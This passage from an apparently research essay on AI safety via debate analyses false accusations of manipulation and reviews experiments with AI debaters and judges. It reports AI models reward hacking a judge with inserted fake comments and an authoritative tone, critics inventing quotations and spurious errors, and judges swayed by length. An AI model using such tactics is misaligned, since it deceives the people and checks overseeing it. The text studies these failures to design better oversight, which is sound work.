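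Opposed interests are more useful when the listener can verify what she hears. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition between them can reduce or remove the decision-maker's need to know the subject or see through their strategies. They also found that when the parties' interests are less opposed, competition is generally not enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker. The first finding supports the hope that a weak judge can supervise strong debaters, but it concerns verifiable information, and a judge usually cannot verify a complaint about tone or emphasis.

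A judge who knows only roughly what the truth is can still catch most false claims. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who must choose between an expert, who knows some number between −1 and 1, and a quack, who knows nothing about it. Each wants to be chosen, and the judge has her own rough estimate of the number. In the equilibrium that is best for her, the expert tells the truth, and she rejects any claim too far from her estimate to be right. If her estimate is never off by more than 0.2, a quack's claim passes this test a little under a fifth of the time. When it does, she still has a 50% chance of choosing the expert, so she chooses correctly about 90% of the time overall.

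Hörner and Onuchic prove that this judge would not identify the expert more often in any more elaborate form of debate, so adding a round of accusations would not help her. But the quack in their model doesn't know the right answer, whereas a dishonest debater may know it and could choose a false answer close enough to it to pass the judge's test.

Talk can also be informative when speakers lose something by lying. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two speakers who both know the truth and want opposite decisions. The decision-maker learns nothing if the speakers lose nothing by misreporting, and everything if they cannot misreport. If larger distortions bring larger losses, each speaker sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the decision-maker learns the truth only some of the time. No speaker tells a lie that would lose them more than they would gain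 by winning. A penalty that rose with the size of a false accusation would therefore limit how much manipulation a debater claims to have found.

When the two speakers are evenly matched, Vaccari's decision-maker sides with the one who makes the more extreme report. This works because a speaker loses a lot by telling an extreme lie. If debaters lost nothing by making accusations, a judge who sided with whoever made the more serious one would only encourage both to escalate.

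Credulous listeners make false accusations more attractive. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, consider a financial analyst who wants investors to overvalue a stock. Some investors take the analyst's figures literally, while others know how much the analyst exaggerates and work out the true value. In the paper's equilibrium, the analyst exaggerates just enough to bring the average valuation to the desired level. If the analyst wants that average to be 2 too high and a fifth of investors are credulous, the analyst must overstate the value by 10, because only the credulous fifth are misled. The fewer credulous investors there are, the more the analyst exaggerates.

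An AI debater trained on the verdicts of many judges is in a similar position, since its reward depends on their average response. Suppose 30% of judges are credulous and act on every accusation, while the rest ignore all accusations. If the dishonest debater always makes an accusation and the honest one makes only true ones, the credulous judges are always wrong and the others are right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy is 49%, so a minority of credulous judges is enough for false accusations to increase the dishonest debater's reward.

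Sophisticated judges would also find it harder than the investors do to work backwards from a report to the truth. The investors can do this only because the scale has no upper limit, so a higher true value can always produce a higher report. An accuser can exaggerate how much bias it has found, but the bare claim that an opponent is manipulating the judge has no stronger version, so it sounds the same whether it is true or false.

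### When fear of exposure deters manipulation

The model's most important simplification is that *q* stays the same whatever the judge does. If debaters avoid manipulation because an opponent might expose it, accusations could be valuable even when they sometimes mislead her. Comparing accuracy at a fixed *q* misses this benefit.

Kovařík and Carey use a similar argument to leave lying out of their mathematical analysis of debate. They say lying is a bad strategy if an opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and penalize it. Manipulation is harder to deter because the judge often has no test for it. They suggest a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that fairness could be harder to judge than the original question.

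Even a judge who makes many mistakes can reduce the advantage gained from manipulation. Without accusations, manipulation in the model turns a certain loss into a certain win, a gain of 100 percentage points. Suppose the judge has a hit rate *h* of 80% and a false-alarm rate *f* of 30%, the dishonest debater always makes an accusation, and the honest one makes only true ones. The dishonest debater then wins 30% of the time without manipulation and 44% with it, so the gain falls to 14 points. In general the gain is (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*), which reaches zero only if the judge always acts on true accusations or always acts on false ones. In the second case, the dishonest debater already wins every debate with a false accusation and needs no other manipulation.

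A gain of 14 points is small enough to deter manipulation only if manipulation has drawbacks that outweigh it, such as a penalty or the loss of space that the debater needs for its arguments. If those drawbacks are equivalent to losing 20 points, for example, the dishonest debater would manipulate the judge only when nobody can expose it.

False accusations by the honest debater weaken this deterrent. If the honest debater makes an accusation in every debate, the dishonest debater wins only 21% of the time without manipulation but still 44% with it, so the gain from manipulation rises to 23 points. The dishonest debater has less reason to avoid manipulation if it will be accused either way.

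Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* models a legal system in which a person's fine depends on the evidence presented, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the person behaved. He concludes that finding the truth plays no direct role in deterrence. On this view, accusations could deter manipulation even if judges often misjudged them, provided that manipulation made a successful accusation more likely.

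A small deterrent effect is enough to reverse the earlier result. At *q* = 0.3, the judge with these error rates is right 65.8% of the time. Without accusations, she would be right less often if the dishonest debater manipulated her in more than 34.2% of debates. Accusations would therefore help if they reduced manipulation from 35% to 30% of debates, even with a false-alarm rate above the 26% limit.

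Deterrence may be hard to sustain, however. When the dishonest debater always accuses and the honest one makes only true accusations, about 23% of accusations are true at *q* = 0.3, but only about 9% at *q* = 0.1. A judge who notices that most accusations are false may start to ignore them all. Her hit rate would then fall along with her false-alarm rate, and manipulation would become more worthwhile again.

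Training could also teach the dishonest debater to manipulate the judge in ways that are harder to expose. If this halved the hit rate to 40% and left the false-alarm rate at 30%, the gain from manipulation would rise from 14 points to 42. At *q* = 0.3, the judge would be right only 57.4% of the time.

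## What AI debaters and AI judges have done

The model in the last section used invented error rates. Recent experiments show how AI critics behave when they benefit from making another system's answer look bad, and how judges respond to them. The critics allege errors, such as a skipped step in a proof. The experiments weren't designed to test accusations of manipulation, but they are the closest evidence available. They probably overstate how well an honest debater would do against such accusations, because a judge can check an alleged error against the answer itself.

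### A critic trained alongside its opponent

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an AI model at Google DeepMind to solve competition-style mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. Here the reward came from a weaker AI judge that stayed the same throughout training. In the simplest version, the model acted only as a generator, writing a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic, reading the solution and writing a short response before the judge decided.

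The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the votes accepted it, the generator earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic's reward depended on the votes, not on whether its criticism was true. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the judge accepted more and more solutions, while the share that were correct rose, peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit mistakes in its grader instead of doing the task. The generator had learned to manipulate the judge without improving the mathematics, by adopting an authoritative tone and inserting comments written as if by someone else, including the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

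With a critic, the generator still took shortcuts, but it did not develop the same tricks, and the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. The critic recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by relying on the judge, or about 45%. This gain is less certain than the effect on the judge because it comes from four training runs with a critic, three without and one rewarded using the correct answers. The analysis also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result look more certain than it is.

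The tricks may have disappeared because the critic deterred them, as Irving and colleagues hoped, but differences in training could also explain it. The runs with a critic used a learning rate four times lower and spent half of each batch training the critic, so the generator had less opportunity to learn habits, good or bad. But preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn went no better than runs without a critic, which suggests that a capable opponent matters. Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand which kinds of hacking debate prevents, or why.

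### How the critic stopped conceding

Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for the critic. In one, they told it to confirm correct solutions and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure. In the other, they told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did under either set of instructions.

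The scoring explains why. Suppose a solution is correct and the judge would accept it on all eight votes. A critic that agrees earns nothing, while one that raises a doubtful objection earns 0.125 if it changes one vote and loses nothing if the objection fails. Premise 5, that the penalty for a false accusation is too small to deter it, therefore held for accusations of error in this game.

Many of the trained critic's objections were still legitimate, because it pointed out steps the generator had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. The quibbles occasionally won a few votes but rarely a majority.

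Only a word limit kept the critic this restrained. In preliminary runs without one, its responses grew much longer and it won almost every case, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the generator's accuracy collapsed, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. The limits may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably produce a hacked judge unless the rules restrict the players.

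The critic was supposed to protect the judge from manipulation, but when it had no word limit, it manipulated the judge. The generator could not object, because it had no second turn in the main version of the game.

### Bluffs and replies before a weaker judge

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on spurious critiques, which allege errors the solution does not contain. It made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. These critiques easily swayed the judge, even though it could have caught many of them by rereading the solution.

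When the generator could reply, this judge became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been under the stronger judge. At least for accusations of error, this is evidence against premise 4, that the honest debater cannot fully undo the effect of an accusation by replying. Preliminary runs with the stronger judge showed no benefit from a reply, because that judge was already performing well.

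In its replies, the generator also learned to use capitals, bold text and accusatory language about the critic, the closest these experiments come to a debater attacking its opponent's conduct. The judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics when it had a reply to read, but the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the reply's facts and how much from its tone.

### Wrong verdicts can still train a good model

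Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of another team, which trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge at about the same time. The generator's solutions improved in that experiment too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. This exploitation got worse as training went on.

The two teams explain this differently. Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the other team's problems were too easy, since its model could already solve most of them and its judge could already mark them before training. They think this led the team to handicap its model by limiting how long its reasoning could be. The other team blames the rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and speaks last. The rules cannot be the whole explanation, because the main game at Google DeepMind had both features and its judge stayed accurate. But that game needed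 a word limit to restrain the critic, so easy problems are probably not the whole explanation either.

Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse because reinforcement learning depends on which solutions earn more reward than others. An overly harsh judge can therefore still favor correct solutions. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and a critic that attacks everything cuts these figures to 50% and 10%. The judge now rejects half of the correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns five times as much as a wrong one on average. If the critic wins almost every case, both figures approach zero and the generator has almost nothing to learn from. This is probably why accuracy collapsed without word limits.

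Brown-Cohen and Kenton use this point to defend a critic that may lie. After training, they would keep only the generator's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty, and they regard a lie by the critic as the game working correctly. They were less satisfied with the critic's actual arguments, which included many superficial attempts to pressure the judge.

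One of the paper's experiments supports their defence. Kenton and colleagues instructed a critic to lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict. The critic alleged arithmetic errors that did not exist, and the judge believed it and gave worse verdicts. The generator's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

The defence applies only when people use debate to train a model. The hospital manager needs an answer about the scheduling software, and a wrong verdict harms her directly.

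Another experiment suggests that convincing a judge of the truth may be harder than Irving and colleagues hoped. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the correct answers, first to mark solutions itself and then to convince the judge of the right verdict. It learned to mark solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn to convince the judge. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict. They add that convincing a judge of the truth seems considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

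### Judges that check criticism and judges that repeat it

A critic behaves very differently when it isn't rewarded for winning. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested existing models without training them. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a critic of the same strength could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answer alone, which is called consultancy.

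Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and wrong answers. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges worked through the problem themselves instead of summarising what the debaters had said. The table shows the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, and how often judges worked through the problem themselves when they reached the right verdict.

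| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

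The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the criticism as a claim to verify instead of testimony. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the last two. With only five pairs, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two conditions from each other or from the effect of the models' general ability.

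In the three successful pairs, the critic helped mainly by reducing the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. But they rarely faced a false accusation, because when these critics were wrong, they had usually approved a bad answer rather than invented a flaw in a good one. These critics resemble the one at Google DeepMind early in its training, when it still conceded often.

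A later post by the same team, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), shows more clearly what happens when a critic is wrong. It compares the judges' recall, a measure of how many cases they identify correctly, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Recall fell from 0.88 to 0.47 for the judge in the larger Qwen pair, from 0.90 to 0.56 for the gpt-oss judge, and from 0.78 to 0.52 for the smallest judge. Some of this drop must be because critics tend to be wrong about the hardest problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, despite instructions to verify the solution and treat both sides critically.

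This is hard to reconcile with a judge that checked the answer 98% of the time. However, the table covers only cases where the judge was right, and the judge may have checked much less often when a mistaken critic misled it. The recall figures also include critics that wrongly approved an answer, so they are not false-alarm rates.

The post also added mathematics problems, and debate beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of models and subjects. Consultancy is a weak baseline, though, because a proposer's one-sided defence can mislead the judge. On mathematics, two judges did no better with a full debate than when they saw only the proposed answer. The smallest judge scored 0.575 with the debate and 0.625 without it, and the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 and 0.750.

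One commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree is just a more elaborate grader, and that supervision of powerful systems must be tested with real opponents. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial and said they also wanted to test adversarial debates under training.

An accusation of manipulation might meet their first condition, because people can't detect by introspection what has swayed them, and an AI debater could be better than the judge at recognising it. The second condition is the problem. Even a judge that checks mathematics carefully would have to take the debater's word for most complaints about tone or emphasis, or ignore them.

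### People and AI models judging the same debates

The judges described so far were all AI models, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both people and AI models judge debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The debates concerned little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and each judge chose between them before and after reading the debate.

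| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The result for people is encouraging but modest. Only about a fifth of the experiment's 507 human decisions belong to this comparison, and by a rough calculation, guessing could easily produce a final accuracy of 57.6% in a group that size. The judges also began below 50%, so random changes of mind could explain some of the improvement. In a separate group that heard from a single AI expert, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so hearing one side showed no benefit.

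Most of the AI judges probably had many of the facts already, so debate could improve their accuracy only a little. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. But this cannot explain why the accuracy of Gemma, a small model, fell by about 25 percentage points, to near chance. Gemma had a good deal of relevant knowledge but stopped relying on it after both sides had argued, even though one side was defending the truth.

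Carro and colleagues also gave some AI judges a true or false general belief in their instructions, and told them to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but it still reached the wrong verdict about four times out of five.

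People can also cling to an answer they already have. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), participants saw an AI system's answers to questions in fields such as law and surgery, then researched them online. They grew more confident in the answers, even when these were wrong. The study had no opposing debater, so it doesn't show how people respond to accusations. But a judge who trusts an AI system this much might ignore a true warning about it as readily as a false one.

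### Panels of judges

Combining several judges' votes helped people more than it helped AI models. When Carro and colleagues grouped the human judges and weighted their votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, people read the debate and then discussed it together, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after.

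Increasing the panel from three AI judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion helped only when Carro and colleagues used seven judges with different models and personas, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

The copies tended to give in to the majority even when they were right. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a false accusation that misleads one of them will probably mislead most of the others, and discussion may then persuade the rest.

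### The advantage of speaking second

Speaking second can also help an accuser. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four AI models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion before an AI judge. In some debates both sides spoke at the same time, and in others the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument. The judge showed a significant bias towards the second speaker when the debaters took turns.

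The debater that speaks last has an extra opportunity to attack and makes the final argument, which nobody can answer. The questions had no correct answers, so the study does not show how often a bias toward that speaker would produce a wrong verdict. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see a similar advantage for their critic, which can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive any attack. A dishonest debater that speaks last could use this advantage to accuse its opponent of manipulation. A vague complaint about the opponent's charm would take up less of its final turn than the elaborate evidence needed for an accusation of error.

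In the same study, Carro and colleagues asked each model for its opinion several times in different words before the debates, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. The models were more persuasive when they defended the opinion they had given, which fits the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when a separate AI judge compared arguments directly, it rated those against a model's own opinion as better written.

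### Whether AI judges overcorrect

Premises 1 and 2 come from research on people, and none of these experiments tests them on machines. Recchia and colleagues note that there has been little empirical work on cognitive biases in the supervision of advanced AI. The experiments do show that AI judges have biases a debater can exploit, including a preference for long answers. They don't show how a judge would respond if warned about such a bias.

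Kenton and colleagues dealt with the preference for length by restricting the critic, so the judge never had to correct for it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that rules in the judge's instructions might also reduce hacking. A rule telling the judge to discount long or emphatic criticism would be the kind of warning psychologists give participants, and it could go wrong in the same way, by leading the judge to reject long criticisms that are correct.

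The little indirect evidence available suggests that judges correct too little. The judges tested by Elasky and colleagues often followed a mistaken critic despite instructions to be critical of both sides, and Claude Sonnet 4 kept false beliefs that it was allowed to revise. Nobody in either case told the judge that a particular feature of an argument was biasing it, so these results are weak evidence of how it would respond to an accusation.

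This would be simple to test directly. Suppose an AI judge accepts a solution 60% of the time when it is worded plainly and 75% of the time when it is worded emphatically. If telling the judge to ignore the wording lowers the 75% to 60%, the judge has corrected by the right amount, and if it lowers it to 45%, the judge has overcorrected. Researchers could then tell the judge that the plain version is manipulative, and any fall below 60% would be an unwarranted correction. To test premise 3 as well, they could have a rival debater make the same claim and compare the two falls.

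Such a test would be cleaner with AI judges than with human ones. Researchers can run the same AI judge on the emphatic and plain versions separately, with no memory of the other, whereas a person who has read the emphatic version cannot judge the plain one afresh.

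## What the honest side and the judging rules can do

A false accusation does lasting harm only if the honest debater cannot repair the damage, which is premise 4. Debaters will keep making such accusations only if the consequences are too mild to deter them, which is premise 5. Research on charges that someone has denied or disproved is relevant to premise 4. Premise 5 depends on the rules of the debate, which its designers can change.

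### Denying the accusation

A plain denial often leaves some of the damage. Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues (1981), in *Incrimination through innuendo*, had people read headlines about political candidates. A headline that only asked whether a candidate was involved in wrongdoing hurt his image almost as much as one that asserted it. Even a denial left a slightly worse impression than a neutral headline. When the newspaper had a poor reputation, readers discounted its assertions, but its questions still swayed them. A dishonest debater could therefore ask the hospital manager why the story about the two hospitals is so neat, without claiming anything she might later find to be false.

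Even disproving a charge may not remove its effect. In the 1975 study mentioned earlier, *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, students kept judging their abilities by feedback they knew was invented. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard could generally correct these mistaken self-views by also explaining how first impressions outlast the evidence for them. McFarland, Cheam and Buehler (2007) replicated the effect in *The perseverance effect in the debriefing paradigm* and found that it also disappeared if students learned that the test itself was bogus, not just their scores.

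The honest debater could tell the manager that its opponent would have made the same accusation against any argument, because any convincing case can be called too tidy. If she accepts this, she learns nothing about the story from the accusation, so this seems a better reply than "my story is not misleading".

A reply may also work better if it explains what made the charge plausible. In *Sources of the continued influence effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert had people read about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many readers still used the paint to explain the fire, but fewer did if the correction also gave another cause, such as arson. The honest debater can likewise explain that the numbers match because the influenza season ended at both hospitals.

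In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with more than 6,500 participants and found that misinformation had only a slight effect on average after it was corrected. Corrections worked less well when the misinformation had been repeated, and better when they came from whoever had spread it. A dishonest debater can repeat its accusation every turn and has no reason to withdraw it. People in these studies also usually had good grounds to believe the correction, while the manager hears the denial from the debater she has just learned to suspect.

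The evidence from AI judges on whether replies help is mixed. As the last section described, a reply protected Google DeepMind's weakened judge from spurious critiques. But Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message, and that removing the later rounds of rebuttal barely changed the judges' scores. Their critics seldom attacked correct answers, though, so the replies had few false criticisms to correct.

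### Raising the point first

Lawyers who know that damaging evidence is coming sometimes disclose it themselves, a tactic called stealing thunder. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) tested it with mock jurors in *The effects of stealing thunder in criminal and civil trials*. The evidence did less harm when the side it damaged brought it up first, apparently because jurors found that side more credible. An honest debater could likewise admit that its story sounds tidy, explain why, and tell the manager where to check the figures.

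The opponent has an effective answer to this. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that it had been used on them. That lawyer was in effect accusing the other side of manipulation, even though its disclosure was honest. A dishonest debater could likewise tell the manager that the honest one warned her only to make her ignore its opponent.

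A warning also introduces a suspicion that the opponent might never have raised. Suppose the honest debater wins 80% of the time if nobody mentions tidiness, 65% if it brings it up itself, and 45% if its opponent brings it up first. It should give the warning only if the chance of an accusation is above about 43%. Against an opponent that accuses in every debate, the warning is worthwhile. But the honest debater must also guess which feature to defend. If it explains the tidiness, its opponent can complain about its confident tone instead.

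### Accusing back, or asking the judge to undo the correction

A knowingly false accusation is itself manipulation, so the honest debater can truthfully accuse its accuser. The manager ended at −0.20 in log odds, so a second correction of just over 0.20 in the other direction would restore the right verdict. But if she acts on counter-accusations, dishonest debaters will make them too, and the accusations will cancel out, as they did in the model.

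The honest debater could instead ask her to reverse her correction. She would then have to estimate how far the accusation moved her, which is as hard as estimating how far the story did. She actually lowered her log odds by 1.59. If she estimates 0.8 and adds that back, she ends at 65% and rules correctly, but with too little confidence. If she estimates 2.5, she ends at 91%, well above the 80% the evidence supports.

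The rules could require the judge to write down her confidence before each turn, so that she doesn't have to guess later what it was. If it fell from 80% to 45% after an accusation, the honest debater could point to the record and ask what new evidence justified the drop. This takes little effort, and it works best when the accusation comes late in the debate and without any other new argument. A dishonest debater would probably respond by making the accusation in the opening turn, before the judge has formed a view to record, or by combining it with a new factual objection so that she can't tell which of the two lowered her confidence.

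### Instructions to the judge

Courts have long used instructions to keep improper influences out of verdicts. *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments* (Wegener, Kerr and colleagues, 2000) applies the flexible correction model to jurors. In this model, an instruction to set something aside can prompt jurors to correct for it, but they still have to decide how much to correct. An instruction about accusations of manipulation would leave a debate judge with the same decision.

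Under the simplest rule, the judge would ignore all accusations of manipulation, including true ones. A dishonest debater could also get around the rule by disguising an accusation as a question about the evidence. For example, it might ask whether the honest debater chose that neighbouring hospital because the figures matched. This is a fair question that no sensible rule would forbid, but it would make the manager suspicious in much the same way.

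A conditional instruction asks the judge to correct her judgment only if she notices something swaying her. Stapel's unreliable experiments seemed to favour such warnings, but the warnings protect a judge only if the influences she notices are the ones that move her. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often that happens. In the study, 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a device meant to exploit a bias, such as jargon or extra length. Of the people who could have identified that side, only 30% (88 participants) did so. They ruled for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

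People who spot a device may therefore resist it. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already ruled against it. Also, nobody in the experiment made an accusation. Under a conditional instruction, a dishonest debater would complain about obvious, harmless features while using devices that most judges miss.

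Judging rules can also give the judge something better to rely on than her own reactions. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. Among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is only an association. Better judges may prefer physical evidence, and a debater that knows judges are told to focus on it can choose which physical evidence to emphasise.

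A stricter rule would require the accuser to quote a passage, name the device in it, and state which way it pushed the judge. This would rule out vague charges of manipulation and give the accused debater something definite to answer and the judge something to verify. A simple text search would also catch invented quotations like those of Google DeepMind's critic before the judge saw them.

However, the judge can verify only that the passage exists. The dishonest debater can quote the honest one accurately ("waits fell by the same 20 minutes at both hospitals") and then invent an effect the words had on her. Checking that effect requires people who have not read the words.

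### The removal test

In a removal test, researchers prepare a second version of the argument without the alleged device. They show each version to a separate group of fresh judges, who hear no accusation. If the device sways judges, the accused debater should win more often with it than without it.

Such a test needs many judges. Suppose a debater wins 70% of the time with the device and 60% without it. Researchers would need about 356 judges per version, or 712 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid each participant, testing one accusation would cost about $3,200. If the device raised the win rate from 60% to only 65%, the test would need about 1,470 judges per version.

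The experiment by Liu and colleagues comes close to a removal test. They used four stories whose culprits were known, with one AI debater accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's arguments to include a device and left the opponent's turns unchanged. The devices were jargon, length, logical fallacies and anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stay close to the first information they receive. On average, a device moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so even 369 judges were too few to show that any particular device worked.

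Ordinary devices probably have smaller effects than these. Liu and colleagues first tried each debate on six AI models and kept it only if the device moved at least one model in the intended direction and none in the other. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of that shift may have been warranted. The opponent's turns stayed the same, so the opponent never responded to the device. This isolates the device's effect, as a removal test should, but the experiment cannot show whether exposing the device would have protected the judges.

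A removal test shows whether a passage influenced judges, but honest explanations influence them too. If the honest debater puts the waiting times in a clear table, more judges may understand the comparison and rule correctly. The test would then find an effect of 10 points and seem to confirm a false accusation of manipulation. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by giving each device to both sides. A device that helps false answers as much as true ones is probably manipulative, while one that helps only true answers probably makes the evidence clearer. This method requires questions with known answers, so it can rate a type of device but not its use in the debate being judged.

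Someone also has to write the version without the device. The accuser would be tempted to remove good evidence along with it, and the accused would be tempted to leave the device in. A neutral writer could tone down emphatic language fairly easily, but could not make the hospital story less tidy without changing the facts, because the two falls really were equal. When a fair second version exists, the verdict can come from the judges who read it, so nobody needs to correct for the device.

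The test is cheap to run with AI judges, but their biases may not match those of people. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly AI judges favored answers padded with harmless generic text. The bias was 0.547 for a small Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for models from the company MiniMax. The same padding could therefore count as serious manipulation in a test with one AI judge and as a minor fault in a test with another. This matters less if the debate's judge is an AI model, since researchers can run the test on that model. If the judge is a person, researchers would need to compare the AI results with human ones from time to time.

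Speaking order may also affect people and AI judges differently. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, whereas the AI judge of moral dilemmas described earlier favoured the second speaker. But each of the four stories used only one order, so differences between the stories could explain the human result.

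Both sides could learn to exploit the test. A manipulator could spread its slant over many small choices, each too weak to detect. A false accuser could make many accusations and hope that one succeeds by luck. At the 5% level, a harmless passage has a 2.5% chance of seeming to help the accused debater. With 20 accusations tested independently, the chance that at least one is confirmed is about 40%.

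### Penalties for false accusations

Checking accusations also makes it possible to punish false ones. Suppose a debater has a 20% chance of winning, and a false accusation raises this to 50% if nobody catches it. If getting caught means only losing that debate, a catch rate of *k* leaves the accuser with a 0.5(1 − *k*) chance of winning, which is better than 20% whenever *k* is below 60%. The threat of losing hardly deters the debater because it would probably have lost anyway.

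An extra fine can make up for a low catch rate. Let *F* be the fine, measured so that a win is worth 1. The accusation stops paying when

0.5(1 − *k*) − *kF* < 0.2

At a catch rate of 30%, any fine above 0.5 (half the value of a win) is enough. The table gives the smallest sufficient fine at several catch rates, both for this debater and for a more desperate one who has only a 5% chance of winning without an accusation.

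| Catch rate | Fine needed at a 20% chance of winning | Fine needed at a 5% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.25 |

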